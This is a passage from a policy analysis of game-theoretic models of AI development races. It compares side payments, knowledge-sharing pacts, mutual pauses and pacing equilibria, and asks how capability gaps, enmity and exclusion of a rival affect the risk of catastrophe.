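In Bova and his co-authors' model, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a consortium that excluded its rival from both the technology and the clause would get no safety benefit from the clause. The consortium could withhold its chips and still invite the rival to sign, but the money would go to good causes, not to the loser. A rival that cared nothing for those causes would gain nothing from the donations. In the formula, if the laggard's w is 1, its effective enmity is still e, however much the leader values the donations. Bova and his co-authors leave clauses that cross borders and include competitors other than firms to future research.

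Paying the laggard directly would do more for safety. Suppose only the leader promises its rival a share t of the prize if the leader wins safely. Losing becomes better for the laggard while winning is worth the same, so the laggard's effective enmity falls from e to e(1 − t). The leader can be fully safe if it promises a share of 1 − Δ/e. With a capability gap Δ of 0.4 and enmity e of 0.9, that is about 56% of the prize.

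The leader gains from this bargain even though it values the laggard's share at a tenth of its own. Its expected payoff rises from 0.44 to 0.50 because the promise removes a 56% risk of disaster. The leader gains in this way whenever enmity is below 1 and the gap is smaller than enmity. But the laggard's payoff rises from 0.04 to 0.60, more than the leader receives, so a government might find it hard to defend such a deal at home.

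Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, also finds that the required share can be large. Two players decide when to deploy a risky AI system, and a catastrophe harms both equally, whoever causes it. A player comparing deploying first with letting the other go first therefore finds the same expected loss on both sides, and the size of the catastrophe drops out of the decision. Guaranteeing part of the prize to the player who goes second weakens the motive to rush. For both to wait as long as would be best for the two together, that part must be

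(1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the probability that the system is safe, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player and I is the cost of the investment. If the system has an even chance of being safe and a catastrophe costs ten times the investment, the share is 45%. It approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse.

A smaller prize can reduce risk even if the loser doesn't receive the difference. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cutting the prize from a half to a quarter of the industry's final value lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. The labs then put about 8% of their computing power into making more capable systems, down from 50%. The paper takes the 75% from a scenario as an assumption, so the change in risk is more informative than its level.

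All these results require the loser to believe the promise. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that firms would evade their obligations through loopholes, accounting or outright refusal. The problem is worse between states, because no court could force a government that had won decisively to hand over half its gains. Money may also be the wrong compensation. Bova and his co-authors assume that competitors can divide and exchange the prize, but a country that fears for its security can't easily accept money instead.

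Promised benefits are easier to believe in if they arrive before the race ends. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, suggests that sharing could temper competition by making losing seem less harmful, and that providers could give access only to countries that adopt common rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of international security agreements, finds precedents in arms control and related fields, where agreements often offered states clear benefits for joining or staying. But GovAI also lists winning market share from China among the reasons for the United States to share its technology. Sharing with everyone except the laggard would not lower the laggard's enmity and could well raise it.

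### Changing enmity, quarrels and time

Each case above sets the gap and enmity separately, but in reality enmity may depend on the gap. A laggard may regard losing as a setback if it is slightly behind, but as subjugation if it is far behind. Starting from a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader becomes less safe as the gap widens if each extra 0.1 of gap adds more than about 0.17 to enmity. The model does not establish whether the real figure is higher or lower.

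The merger calculation also assumes that four former rivals act as one. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) assumes instead that developers find it hard to set up a direct deal, agree on how to share intellectual property and verify that the other side complies. It proposes an intermediary that arranges cooperation for a fee. Developers who pool their computing power and data make faster progress, which raises the risk of catastrophe, and the fee is meant to cover that extra risk. The one-shot race ignores this danger. The mechanism also uses exclusion differently, as a threat against members who try to bypass the intermediary. The threat gives a developer a reason to behave well only if that developer can join the arrangement.

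Finally, the one-shot race leaves out time, so a gap that exclusion opens never closes. The laggard's resentment could outlast the few years that Amodei expects from the buffer. If the gap returned to 0.3 while enmity stayed at 0.9, the leader's safety would be 0.33 and the laggard's planned safety 0.03, both well below their levels before the exclusion.

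## Races over several periods: when the laggard gambles and when it accepts a deal

In the one-shot race, a larger capability gap makes the leader safer. But in Stafford and colleagues' multi-period game, a gap can be much more dangerous than a tie if the laggard is both capable and hostile.

The paper by Stafford and colleagues has circulated since November 2022 as a draft marked preliminary. GovAI lists no journal version, and Fudenberg and Koh still cited the 2022 draft in September 2026, so the results may never have passed peer review.

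### Three levels of knowledge

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. At the end of every period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up by one. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. A state at level 2 can deploy either a stronger version, at the limit of its knowledge, or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can deploy only the weaker version, which is at the limit of its knowledge.

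A version of the technology includes both its design and the way a state uses it. President Eisenhower, for example, authorised American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. That made a quick response more certain but raised the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

Four numbers describe what can happen when a state below level 3 deploys:

- δ<sub>0</sub> is the probability of a disaster if the state deploys at the limit of its knowledge.
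- δ<sub>1</sub> is the smaller probability of a disaster if it deploys one level below its limit.
- σ<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the weaker version fails harmlessly, so that the race goes on.
- σ<sub>2</sub> is the same probability for the stronger version, and is lower than σ<sub>1</sub>.

The weaker version therefore ends the race, by victory or disaster, with probability 1 − σ<sub>1</sub>. Stafford and his co-authors call this "low-tech performance". If both states deploy in the same period, the more powerful version gets the first chance to win or cause a disaster. If the versions are equally powerful, the order is random. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins without risk whenever it gets a turn.

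A disaster gives both states −1. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is enmity. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the one-shot race. The game often has several equilibria, and Stafford and his co-authors always look at the one with the lowest overall risk of disaster, so their results describe the best case.

### When rivals are level

If two states are both at level 2 and both wait, one of them eventually reaches level 3 and wins safely. Each is equally likely to get there first, so waiting is worth −e/2 to each.

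Suppose one state tries the weaker version instead. With probability 1 − σ<sub>1</sub> the attempt ends the race, and the state no longer faces the expected loss of e/2. With probability δ<sub>1</sub> the attempt causes a disaster, which costs 1. Trying is worthwhile if

(1 − σ<sub>1</sub>)e/2 > δ<sub>1</sub>, that is, if e(1 − σ<sub>1</sub>) > 2δ<sub>1</sub>.

In one of the paper's examples, δ<sub>1</sub> is 0.01, δ<sub>0</sub> is 0.11 and σ<sub>2</sub> is 0.75, and each state has a 1% chance per period of moving up a level. If the weaker version ends the race 14% of the time, the boundary is at an enmity of 0.02/0.14, or about 0.14. At or below that level of enmity, both states wait until one has mastered the technology, and there is no risk. Above it, both try the weaker version.

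### Why a capable laggard gambles

Suppose one state is still at level 1. Once enmity is above about 0.16 in this example, the leader no longer waits. It tries its weaker version repeatedly, with a 1% risk each time, and a laggard that does nothing will almost certainly lose. Waiting therefore gives the laggard a payoff of nearly −e, about twice as bad as in a tie.

The laggard's own attempt also ends the race 14% of the time, but the odds are much worse because the laggard is working at the limit of its knowledge: an 11% chance of disaster and only a 3% chance of winning. At an enmity of 0.85, the attempt is still worthwhile for the laggard. Its expected payoff is about −0.85 without the attempt, so a disaster lowers its payoff by only 0.15, while a victory raises it by 0.85. As a rule of thumb, the laggard gambles if e(1 − σ<sub>1</sub>) is greater than δ<sub>0</sub>. Solving the whole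 game with these numbers shows that the laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of 0.79.

Proposition 2 of the paper gives the general pattern. There is a threshold τ, which lies between 2δ<sub>1</sub> and 1 − σ<sub>2</sub> − δ<sub>0</sub> + δ<sub>1</sub>, and three cases follow:

- If e(1 − σ<sub>1</sub>) is above τ, a gap is more dangerous than a tie.
- If it is above 2δ<sub>1</sub> but no higher than τ, a tie is more dangerous than a gap.
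- If it is 2δ<sub>1</sub> or less, neither carries any risk.

In the example, τ must lie between 0.02 and 0.15, and an enmity of 0.79 gives a value of about 0.11. The paper reports only which situation is riskier, so the percentages below are new calculations from its rules.

| Enmity | What the states do when there is a gap | Risk with a gap | Risk when level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.14 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
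| 0.14 to 0.16 | Both wait unless the laggard catches up | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.16 to 0.79 | The leader tries the weaker version and the laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| Above 0.79 | Both try the weaker version | 41% | 6.8% |

In this example, the laggard holds back over most of the middle range, and the gap is safer than the tie by only a tenth of a percentage point, because someone keeps trying the weaker version in either case. Above 0.79, the laggard gambles. If it then catches up, the risk falls from 41% to 6.8%, because it can use the same version at a risk of 1% rather than 11%.

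A very weak laggard gives up because its attempts would hardly ever succeed. If the weaker version ends the race 12% of the time rather than 14%, an attempt has only a 1% chance of winning, and the laggard doesn't gamble until enmity reaches 0.94. Stafford and his co-authors compare the states to runners. A runner far behind accepts defeat, and one level with a rival can hope to win fairly, but one slightly behind may be able to win only by cutting across the infield.

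Proposition 2 holds when δ<sub>1</sub> is low, δ<sub>0</sub> is in a middle range, and knowledge grows either slowly enough or fast enough. If δ<sub>0</sub> were too high, no laggard would gamble, however hostile it was, and if it were too low, tied states would use their strongest versions too. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the paper's numerical tests, the tie was at least as safe as the gap for a wide range of other values, provided enmity and low-tech performance were high enough.

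### What exclusion does to a capable laggard

Excluding the laggard can keep it at level 1, weaken the version it already has, or raise its enmity.

Keeping the laggard at level 1 makes gambling slightly more attractive, because the laggard can no longer win by catching up. In the example, it starts to gamble at an enmity of 0.77 instead of 0.79. The effect is small because the laggard had little chance of catching up in time anyway.

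Greater enmity can raise the risk much more. If exclusion raises enmity from 0.7 to 0.85, the risk jumps from 6.7% to 41%, even though the leader's lead is unchanged. But if exclusion also weakens the technology so that an attempt ends the race only 12% of the time, the laggard still waits at an enmity of 0.85, and the risk stays below 8%. (The model weakens both states' technology equally.) The provocation claim is therefore most plausible for measures that leave a rival angry and still able to act, and the buffer claim for measures that reduce what the rival can do with the technology it has.

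Stafford and his co-authors use their model to suggest that, when a laggard is ready to gamble, other countries might make the world safer by helping it catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They warn against relying on either approach, since reducing enmity or persuading both sides not to deploy the technology may be more effective. In their model, more enmity never lowers the risk, whereas the effect of a larger gap depends on the other parameters. Widening the gap also has to push the laggard past the point where it is frustrated but still capable, and the model gives no way to tell how far away that point is for a real country.

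The leader may also react to a reckless laggard by taking more risk itself, because winning quickly prevents the laggard from causing a disaster. In an example with an enmity of 0.6, the leader uses its strongest version while the laggard gambles and switches to the weaker one when the laggard stops. This reason for haste disappears if a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Stafford and his co-authors find that their main results hold in that case too, since both states still want to win.

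They also extend the game to three states. One leader and two laggards is the safest arrangement when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be safer than either. This does not clearly support admitting one rival to the front and shutting out another, because the two leaders are separate competitors rather than members of a consortium. The finding comes from numerical examples, not a general proof.

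The model leaves out several factors that affect how much a lead discourages a laggard. In it, research costs nothing, so a state never drops out to save money. A state learns at the same speed however hard it tries, and its chance of ending the race with a given version doesn't depend on how far behind it is. If a race ended when one side got far enough ahead, Stafford and his co-authors expect that states would cut the most corners near that point.

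### Safer technology can raise the risk

If a technology becomes less dangerous, states may use it more. In the model, this *risk compensation* can outweigh the benefit of the improvement. In another of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster one level below a state's limit, and a state has a 25% chance per period of moving up. The weaker version fails harmlessly half the time and the stronger one 5% of the time. The paper reports the values of δ<sub>0</sub> at which the states change their behaviour, but the overall risks in this table are again new calculations.

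| Risk of deploying at the limit (δ<sub>0</sub>) | What the states do | Overall risk, starting from a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 17% | Both always deploy at the limit | Rises from 5% to 18% |
| 17% to about 20% | The laggard waits and the leader uses its weaker version, but both deploy at the limit if they draw level | 9% to 10% |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |

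Suppose safety research cuts the risk of deploying at the limit from 25% to 15%. The overall risk rises from 4% to 16%, because both states start deploying versions they had considered too dangerous. Even if the research cut the risk of deploying at the limit to 5%, the overall risk would still be slightly above 4%.

At an enmity of 0.6, the same improvement lowers the overall risk from 27% to 16%. States that hostile already deploy at the limit when the risk is 25%, so making the technology safer doesn't lead them to do anything new. Stafford and his co-authors conclude that small safety advances are more likely to backfire between moderate rivals than between bitter ones.

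They suggest that researchers might wait to share safety work on powerful weapons until it greatly reduces the danger, or might make a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have refrained from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. A modest improvement in reliability might end that restraint while much of the danger remained. A little surprisingly, the analysis also implies that a consortium has more reason to share safety research with a very hostile excluded rival than with a moderately hostile one.

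Risk compensation requires that danger can deter states. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe doesn't discourage early deployment. Players in a "suicide region" deploy early even though they expect to lose by it, and this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In Stafford et al.'s model, danger can deter a state, because if it waits, it may reach a level at which the technology is safe, and its rival may wait too.

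### Trading knowledge for restraint

Stafford and his co-authors allow strategies that depend only on the states' current knowledge. This rules out deals, because neither state can punish the other for breaking one. In *The IAEA Solution*, also a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a race in which states can punish each other for breaking a deal. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not making weapons.

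Two states build up basic knowledge of AI. In each period a state can do research, which costs 1 and has a fixed chance of producing a discovery. Any new discovery at the frontier may be *transformative AI*, a breakthrough that ends the contest, but nobody knows beforehand which one will be. The state that reaches transformative AI first receives a benefit in every later period, and the other bears a cost. Research can also cause a failure that harms both states, such as an accident with an untested system.

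Ordinary discoveries are valuable too. A state gets the full benefit of a discovery that only it has, and half the benefit of one that both states have. If the states ignore each other's past behaviour, they race, although a laggard that is too far behind may drop out.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough to itself. If the laggard does any research or the leader fails to share, both go back to racing and never cooperate again.

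Under a deal, the leader is certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research. Both benefit from fewer failures, because only one state is experimenting. On average, the laggard's knowledge grows as fast as it would in a race, so sharing doesn't reduce the leader's advantage in ordinary technology any more than racing would.

### The right gap and the right prize

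In the paper's main example, research succeeds 40% of the time, and one frontier discovery in ten is transformative. Each ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 a period. The winner of the contest gains 1 a period and the loser loses 4. Each state also loses an expected 0.25 to failures in a period of research, and payoffs count for 5% less with each period of delay.

With these numbers, a laggard never drops out of a race. If it rediscovers something the leader already has, it gets half the benefit, 0.45, in every later period. Those benefits are worth 8.55 today, or 3.42 after allowing for the 40% chance of success. The research costs 1.25, so the laggard would do it even if it had no hope of winning.

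Whether the two states can make a deal depends on how far apart they are:

- At a gap of one discovery, the laggard refuses, because it has a good chance of winning the race.
- At a gap of two, both accept.
- At a gap of three or more, the leader refuses.

The leader refuses a deal at large gaps because the gain from cheating is the same at every gap, while the risk falls as its lead grows. If it keeps one discovery to itself, it gets 0.9 a period from it instead of 0.45, and the difference is again worth 8.55 today. Cheating leads to a race, which the leader is less likely to lose the further ahead it is. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect, since the gap must be neither too small nor too large for a deal.

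They find the effect when discoveries are frequent, ordinary discoveries have a middling value, any one discovery is unlikely to be transformative, and the stakes of the contest are high. High stakes are needed to persuade the leader, since a laggard that is far enough behind will always accept. If losing reduces a side's payoff by 1 a period instead of 4, the laggard in the example would take the deal at any gap, but the leader would not offer it at any gap. The need for high stakes is surprising, because one might expect a bigger prize to make rivals less willing to cooperate.

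A large enough gap prevents a race unless ordinary discoveries are worth too much. A distant laggard may stop research without any deal because continuing is no longer worthwhile. If it would continue, the leader may still share to avoid the failures the laggard would cause, when those failures are damaging enough. Whether shutting out a rival makes it give up therefore depends partly on how profitable everyday AI is. Anthropic and OpenAI already earn large revenues from it, which suggests that a distant laggard would have good reason to continue.

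### Why the leader keeps its word

No court can enforce this pact. The leader keeps sharing because the laggard could start racing again, and sharing preserves that threat by keeping the gap constant. Fudenberg and Koh's game also relies on the threat of renewed racing, but there the threat makes firms hold back rather than share.

If the leader makes regular payments to keep the laggard out of the race, the gap grows and the laggard's threat to race weakens. Eventually the leader can stop paying without risk. The laggard expects this and would start racing shortly before, so the leader would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and race.

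Payments sometimes work where sharing does not. Sharing has the advantage when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. If discoveries come slowly, the moment when the leader could stop paying may be so distant that the laggard is content to wait. The side payments and donations discussed for the one-shot race depend on the winner's honesty after it has won, whereas under this pact the laggard receives its benefits while it can still retaliate. The pact does not protect the laggard against the leader's final victory, so it is only attractive to a state that can accept losing.

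The pact can also work without perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager consider a laggard that can do research in secret. It can't openly use anything it finds without giving itself away, and a failure would expose it. Secret research is therefore not worthwhile if transformative AI is many periods away or if failures are likely or damaging. But in some other cases the laggard would cheat, and the leader, expecting this, would never share.

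In another version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares one discovery at a time on a fixed schedule. If the leader goes a long time without a discovery, it has nothing left to share, and the arrangement can break down because the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or dishonest. Each version hides only one side's actions, so neither shows that a pact would survive if both sides' actions were hidden.

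### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries gave up nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of weapons technology, but many other countries objected to a permanent division between those with the bomb and those without. American intelligence had judged in 1958 that several of these countries could make nuclear weapons within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft in response, and the version the United Nations General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised the exchange of peaceful nuclear technology.

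Nuclear nonproliferation fits the Goldilocks effect fairly well. Some countries were close enough to building a bomb that the superpowers wanted a deal, but most were far enough away that they wanted civilian nuclear help. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons and only nine have them, though this is partly because of alliances and security guarantees.

The case also supports some doubts about the pact. The historian Dane Swango denies that the treaty was a bargain of this kind, because the United States was not committed to helping countries that signed and did help some that had not. A more serious objection is that some studies find that countries which received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek and acquire weapons. One of these studies also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely, so the effect of assistance may depend on the conditions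 attached. The bomb also already existed in 1968, so the nuclear powers were not asking other countries to stay out of a race for something still unknown.

### Admitting a rival later

Amodei's coalition is meant to grow over time, and it might hope to bring in China by first building a lead and then offering a share of the technology. In Stafford and Trager's model, this can work if the laggard is one discovery behind, because exclusion that widens the gap to two makes a deal possible. But if the laggard is already two behind, widening the gap to three makes the leader unwilling to share, and the two states race until one reaches transformative AI.

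A promise to admit the rival later has the same weakness as a promise to keep paying it. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it no longer fears the rival and has less reason to keep its word. A rival that understands this will not hold back in the meantime. The offer is more believable if the leader makes it while the rival can still compete, and if the benefits start immediately.

The pact partly excludes the laggard, which gets older technology but never the final breakthrough. Stafford and Trager count lifting export controls as one way of sharing technology, so a government could relax chip controls step by step in return for verified restraint, and restore them if the laggard broke the deal. This differs from using controls to put the rival out of the race permanently, because the deal requires a rival that could re-enter the race.

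Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a reason to prefer a larger gap. He models an agreement between two countries to pause AI development, which holds only while each has time to respond if the other secretly advances. In his illustrative example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because most of the follower's progress had come from the leader's discoveries. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan therefore agrees with Stafford and Trager that a very close rival is hard to hold to an agreement. But in his model, measures that slow the follower lengthen the response time, and the leader wants to cooperate to avoid a catastrophe as well as because it fears losing.

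Computing power also keeps growing during Gan's pause, so the follower could close the same gap faster each month. In his example, voluntary cooperation lasts just under 19 months. Stafford and Trager assume that discoveries come at a constant rate. If research speeds up instead, a pact that keeps the gap at two discoveries would give the leader less and less warning of a breach, and a gap that was right at the start might become too small.

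Keeping the laggard in reach is also risky if enmity is high. The laggard could resume racing at any time, and Stafford and colleagues show that a laggard is most dangerous when it is both capable and hostile. In Stafford and Trager's model, failures are repeated, limited harms rather than one disaster that ends the game, and the model doesn't include how much either state invests in safety. Their pact reduces the number of failures while it lasts. If it broke down, the leader would face a laggard made more capable by the leader's technology, and whether that laggard gambled would depend on how hostile it had become.

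## Models in which the leader can pause

Under Stafford and Trager's pact, the laggard stops and the leader continues. In three other recent models, the leader can stop or at least slow down, but the results differ on whether a bigger lead makes it more willing to do so.

### Racing or pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Edward Roussel and six co-authors reply to critics of a ban on superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at almost all economically relevant thinking. The critics argue that no state could risk stopping while its rival continued. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that called for the ban in October 2025. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed.

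Each of two states either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level s of 0.85. A state that wins by racing therefore has a 15% chance of causing a disaster. This figure is a rough judgement that Roussel and his co-authors base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

As in the one-shot race, precautions cost speed, so racing is worth an extra 0.15 of capability. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

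P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the capability gap and σ is the amount of luck. If only the leader races, Δ + 0.15 replaces Δ, and if only the laggard races, Δ − 0.15 does. Roussel and his co-authors describe σ as uncertainty about the technology, including whether superintelligence is possible at all. But someone always wins in their formula, so σ can only stand for luck. It is 1 divided by decisiveness, and a σ of 0.1 is the same as the decisiveness of 10 in the earlier examples.

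A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C. W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. Letting C exceed 1 only changes the scale of the payoffs, although Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure from Armstrong and his co-authors. Compared with winning safely, a state loses W if its rival wins safely and 1 + C in a disaster. Its enmity is therefore W/(1 + C), and its choices depend on W and C only through this ratio. With W at 1 and C at 2, for example, enmity is one third. The new element in the model is that safety is a yes-or-no choice.

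### When each state pauses

Suppose first that the laggard pauses. Racing would raise the leader's chance of winning from P to a higher value, P<sub>R</sub>, but each win would be worth less. Compared with losing safely, a safe win is worth W and a win by racing is worth W − (1 − s)(1 + C). So the leader pauses if

P × W ≥ P<sub>R</sub> × [W − (1 − s)(1 + C)].

Writing B for (1 − s)/σ, the ratio P/P<sub>R</sub> equals P + (1 − P)exp(−B), and the condition becomes

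C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

Now suppose the laggard races. If the leader pauses, its chance of winning drops from P to P<sub>S</sub>. Compared with losing to a racing laggard, a win by racing is worth sW and a safe win is worth sW + (1 − s)(1 + C). The same steps give

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

The laggard's two conditions are the same as the leader's, except that P replaces 1 − P. Since P is at least one half, it takes a worse disaster to make the laggard pause than to make the leader pause. The leader already wins most of the time, so it would gain few extra wins by racing.

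The following table gives the smallest C at which each state pauses, for a W of 1 and a σ of 0.1.

| | Gap of 0.05 | Gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses if the laggard pauses | 0.96 | Any C |
| Leader pauses if the laggard races | 6.4 | Any C |
| Laggard pauses if the leader pauses | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Laggard pauses if the leader races | 11.3 | 17.8 |

Four outcomes are possible, and Roussel and his co-authors name each one:

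- In "Preemption", the only equilibrium is for both to race. At a gap of 0.05, this happens when C is below 2.2.
- In "Trust", both racing and both pausing are equilibria. At the same gap, this happens when C is between 2.2 and 6.4.
- In "Safe Harmony", the only equilibrium is for both to pause. This requires a C above 6.4 at the small gap and above 3.9 at the large one.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. At a gap of 0.3, this happens whenever C is below 3.9.

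When C is 2 and the gap is small, the laggard gets 0.40 by racing against a leader that pauses and 0.38 by pausing, so it races. The leader then gets 0.23 by racing and only 0.05 by pausing, so it races too, and the risk of disaster is 15%. When the gap is large, the leader wins 82% of the time if it pauses while the laggard races. It gets 0.76 by pausing and 0.51 by racing, so it pauses. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18%.

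Subversion is much safer than a race between both states. The laggard causes a disaster only if it wins, so the risk is 15% of 18%, or 2.7%. With these numbers, Subversion becomes possible once the gap passes about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 that racing is worth.

But a wider gap can also rule out a mutual pause. At a C of 3, two states separated by 0.05 might both pause if each trusted the other to do so. The risk would be 0% if they both paused and 15% otherwise. If exclusion widened the gap to 0.3, the laggard would race whatever it expected the leader to do, and the risk would be 2.7%. Exclusion would therefore lower the average risk unless the states had been more than 82% likely to both pause without it.

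In this model, being far behind never makes the laggard give up. It sacrifices nothing by racing and can multiply a tiny chance of winning by almost 4.5, so when C is below about 4.2 it races at every large gap. The danger still shrinks as the gap grows, because a laggard that far behind seldom wins. More luck also makes the laggard willing to join a pause at a lower C. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers that threshold from 2.2 to 1.0 at the small gap and from 3.9 to 1.9 at the large one.

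These results depend on the model's odd assumption that a state can pause and still win. "Pausing" here is closer to developing AI with full precautions than to the ban that Roussel and his co-authors defend. If the leader stood still and the laggard went on to win, the leader in the example with a gap of 0.3 and a C of 2 would get −0.3 by pausing, so it would race instead.

Roussel and his co-authors also argue that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more damaging, which would make a mutual pause more likely. They cite open letters from researchers, the new AI safety institutes, a 2023 declaration on AI risk by 28 countries, and opinion polls, mostly of Americans. But a mutual pause depends on the laggard's threshold, which is higher than the leader's, and American opinion is weak evidence of what China would accept.

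### A race with no finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, two firms earn profits until a disaster happens, and neither can win the race. The leader alone creates risk, when it is above a safety threshold that rises over time. At a distance D above the threshold, the hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, is λ<sub>0</sub> + φ(D). The hazard jumps by λ<sub>0</sub> at the threshold, and φ increases with D, but less and less steeply. A leader that stops above the threshold still risks disaster until the threshold catches up.

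In what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing equilibrium, the laggard always races. The leader advances a distance it chooses and then waits. If the safety threshold reaches the leader first, the leader moves with it, at speed g and without risk, until the laggard arrives. If the laggard arrives first, both firms wait for the threshold. Once the laggard and the threshold have both arrived, the firms advance together at speed g.

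The leader chooses how far to race before pausing. It may stop at once, race a little further because the added capability keeps earning profits during the wait, or never stop. While the leader waits, the laggard's racing brings the truce closer and does no harm, since only the higher capability affects the hazard.

The equilibrium depends on how high the hazard is. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ everywhere above the threshold, and firms discount future profits at rate r. Let α be the effect of a firm's own progress on its profits, and β the effect of its rival's progress. If the firms stay level, their profits grow at rate α − β when they race and g(α − β) when they pace. Per unit of current profit, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) and racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), so pacing is better for both firms if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

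A second cutoff comes from asking what a leader would do against a rival that always races. By slowing to speed g, the leader gives up (1 − g)α of its own growth and gets no slowdown in return. It does this only if the hazard it avoids is greater than that. The three regions are as follows:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two level firms at the threshold can't sustain pacing.
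- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing. Even in the highest region, firms that start too far above the threshold keep racing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

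Stronger rivalry makes restraint easier here. With α at 2, g at one half and a constant hazard, raising β from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1. Each firm benefits more when its rival slows down, so a truce is worth more to both. In the one-shot race, by contrast, greater enmity always raises the average risk. The difference arises partly because β measures lost profit. It doesn't describe a government that would accept a high risk of disaster to keep its rival from winning.

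### How a longer lead can keep the leader racing

In the one-shot race, a leader uses any extra lead to increase safety. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their pacing equilibrium, a wider gap can make a leader race when it would otherwise have stopped, but never the reverse.

The reason is that the leader's reward for stopping is the truce, which begins only when the laggard draws level. Until then the laggard's progress eats into the leader's profits. With a constant hazard, stopping at the threshold is worth

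1/b + [1/(r − g(α − β)) − 1/b] exp(−bΔ/(1 − g)), where b = r + β − gα.

This equals the value of pacing together if the gap Δ is zero, and it falls towards 1/b as Δ grows, where 1/b is the value of slowing down when the rival never does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. For a leader that is Δ ahead, stopping is worth 0.333 + 0.067 exp(−6Δ), and racing forever at a hazard of λ is worth 1/(2 + λ). When λ is 0.9, racing is worth 0.345. A leader that is 0.1 ahead gets 0.370 by stopping, so it stops. A leader that is 0.5 ahead would get only 0.337, so it keeps racing, and a disaster is then certain to happen eventually.

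The table below applies their formulas to other constant hazards. A firm that races for one unit of time gains one unit of capability. The final column covers hidden progress, which is explained below.

| Hazard | Equilibria | Widest gap at which a leader at the threshold stops | Longest lag at which two level firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing only | None | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.04 | 0.09 |
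| 0.75 | Racing or pacing | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 1.1 | Pacing only | Any | Any |

The numbers are illustrative, but the pattern counts against the buffer claim. Over the middle range of hazards, exclusion that widens the gap could lead the leader to keep going rather than slow down. Slowing the laggard could have a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh give both firms the same top speed, but if the laggard could advance no faster than the safety threshold, it would never catch a leader that paced. The leader could then expect no truce, and would slow down only if the hazard were above the upper cutoff.

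Above that cutoff, a leader at the threshold paces however far ahead it is. If the danger is as severe as Amodei believes, and companies take it as seriously as he does, the leader's restraint in this model doesn't depend on a lead over China. If companies think the danger is moderate, a longer lead could make them less careful.

### Progress that the rival can't see

In the main version of the game, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version with a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Before deployment, a model is hidden from the rival and brings neither profit nor danger. In the middle range of hazards, two firms at the threshold can keep pacing if each threatens to race forever once it detects a breach.

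A firm that breaks the truce gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, which the rival can't make up because it can't go any faster. At a hazard of 0.9, pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to 0.61, but at 0.6 the limit is only 0.09. When the hazard is above the upper cutoff, danger alone restrains the firms, and pacing can be sustained at any lag. Racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

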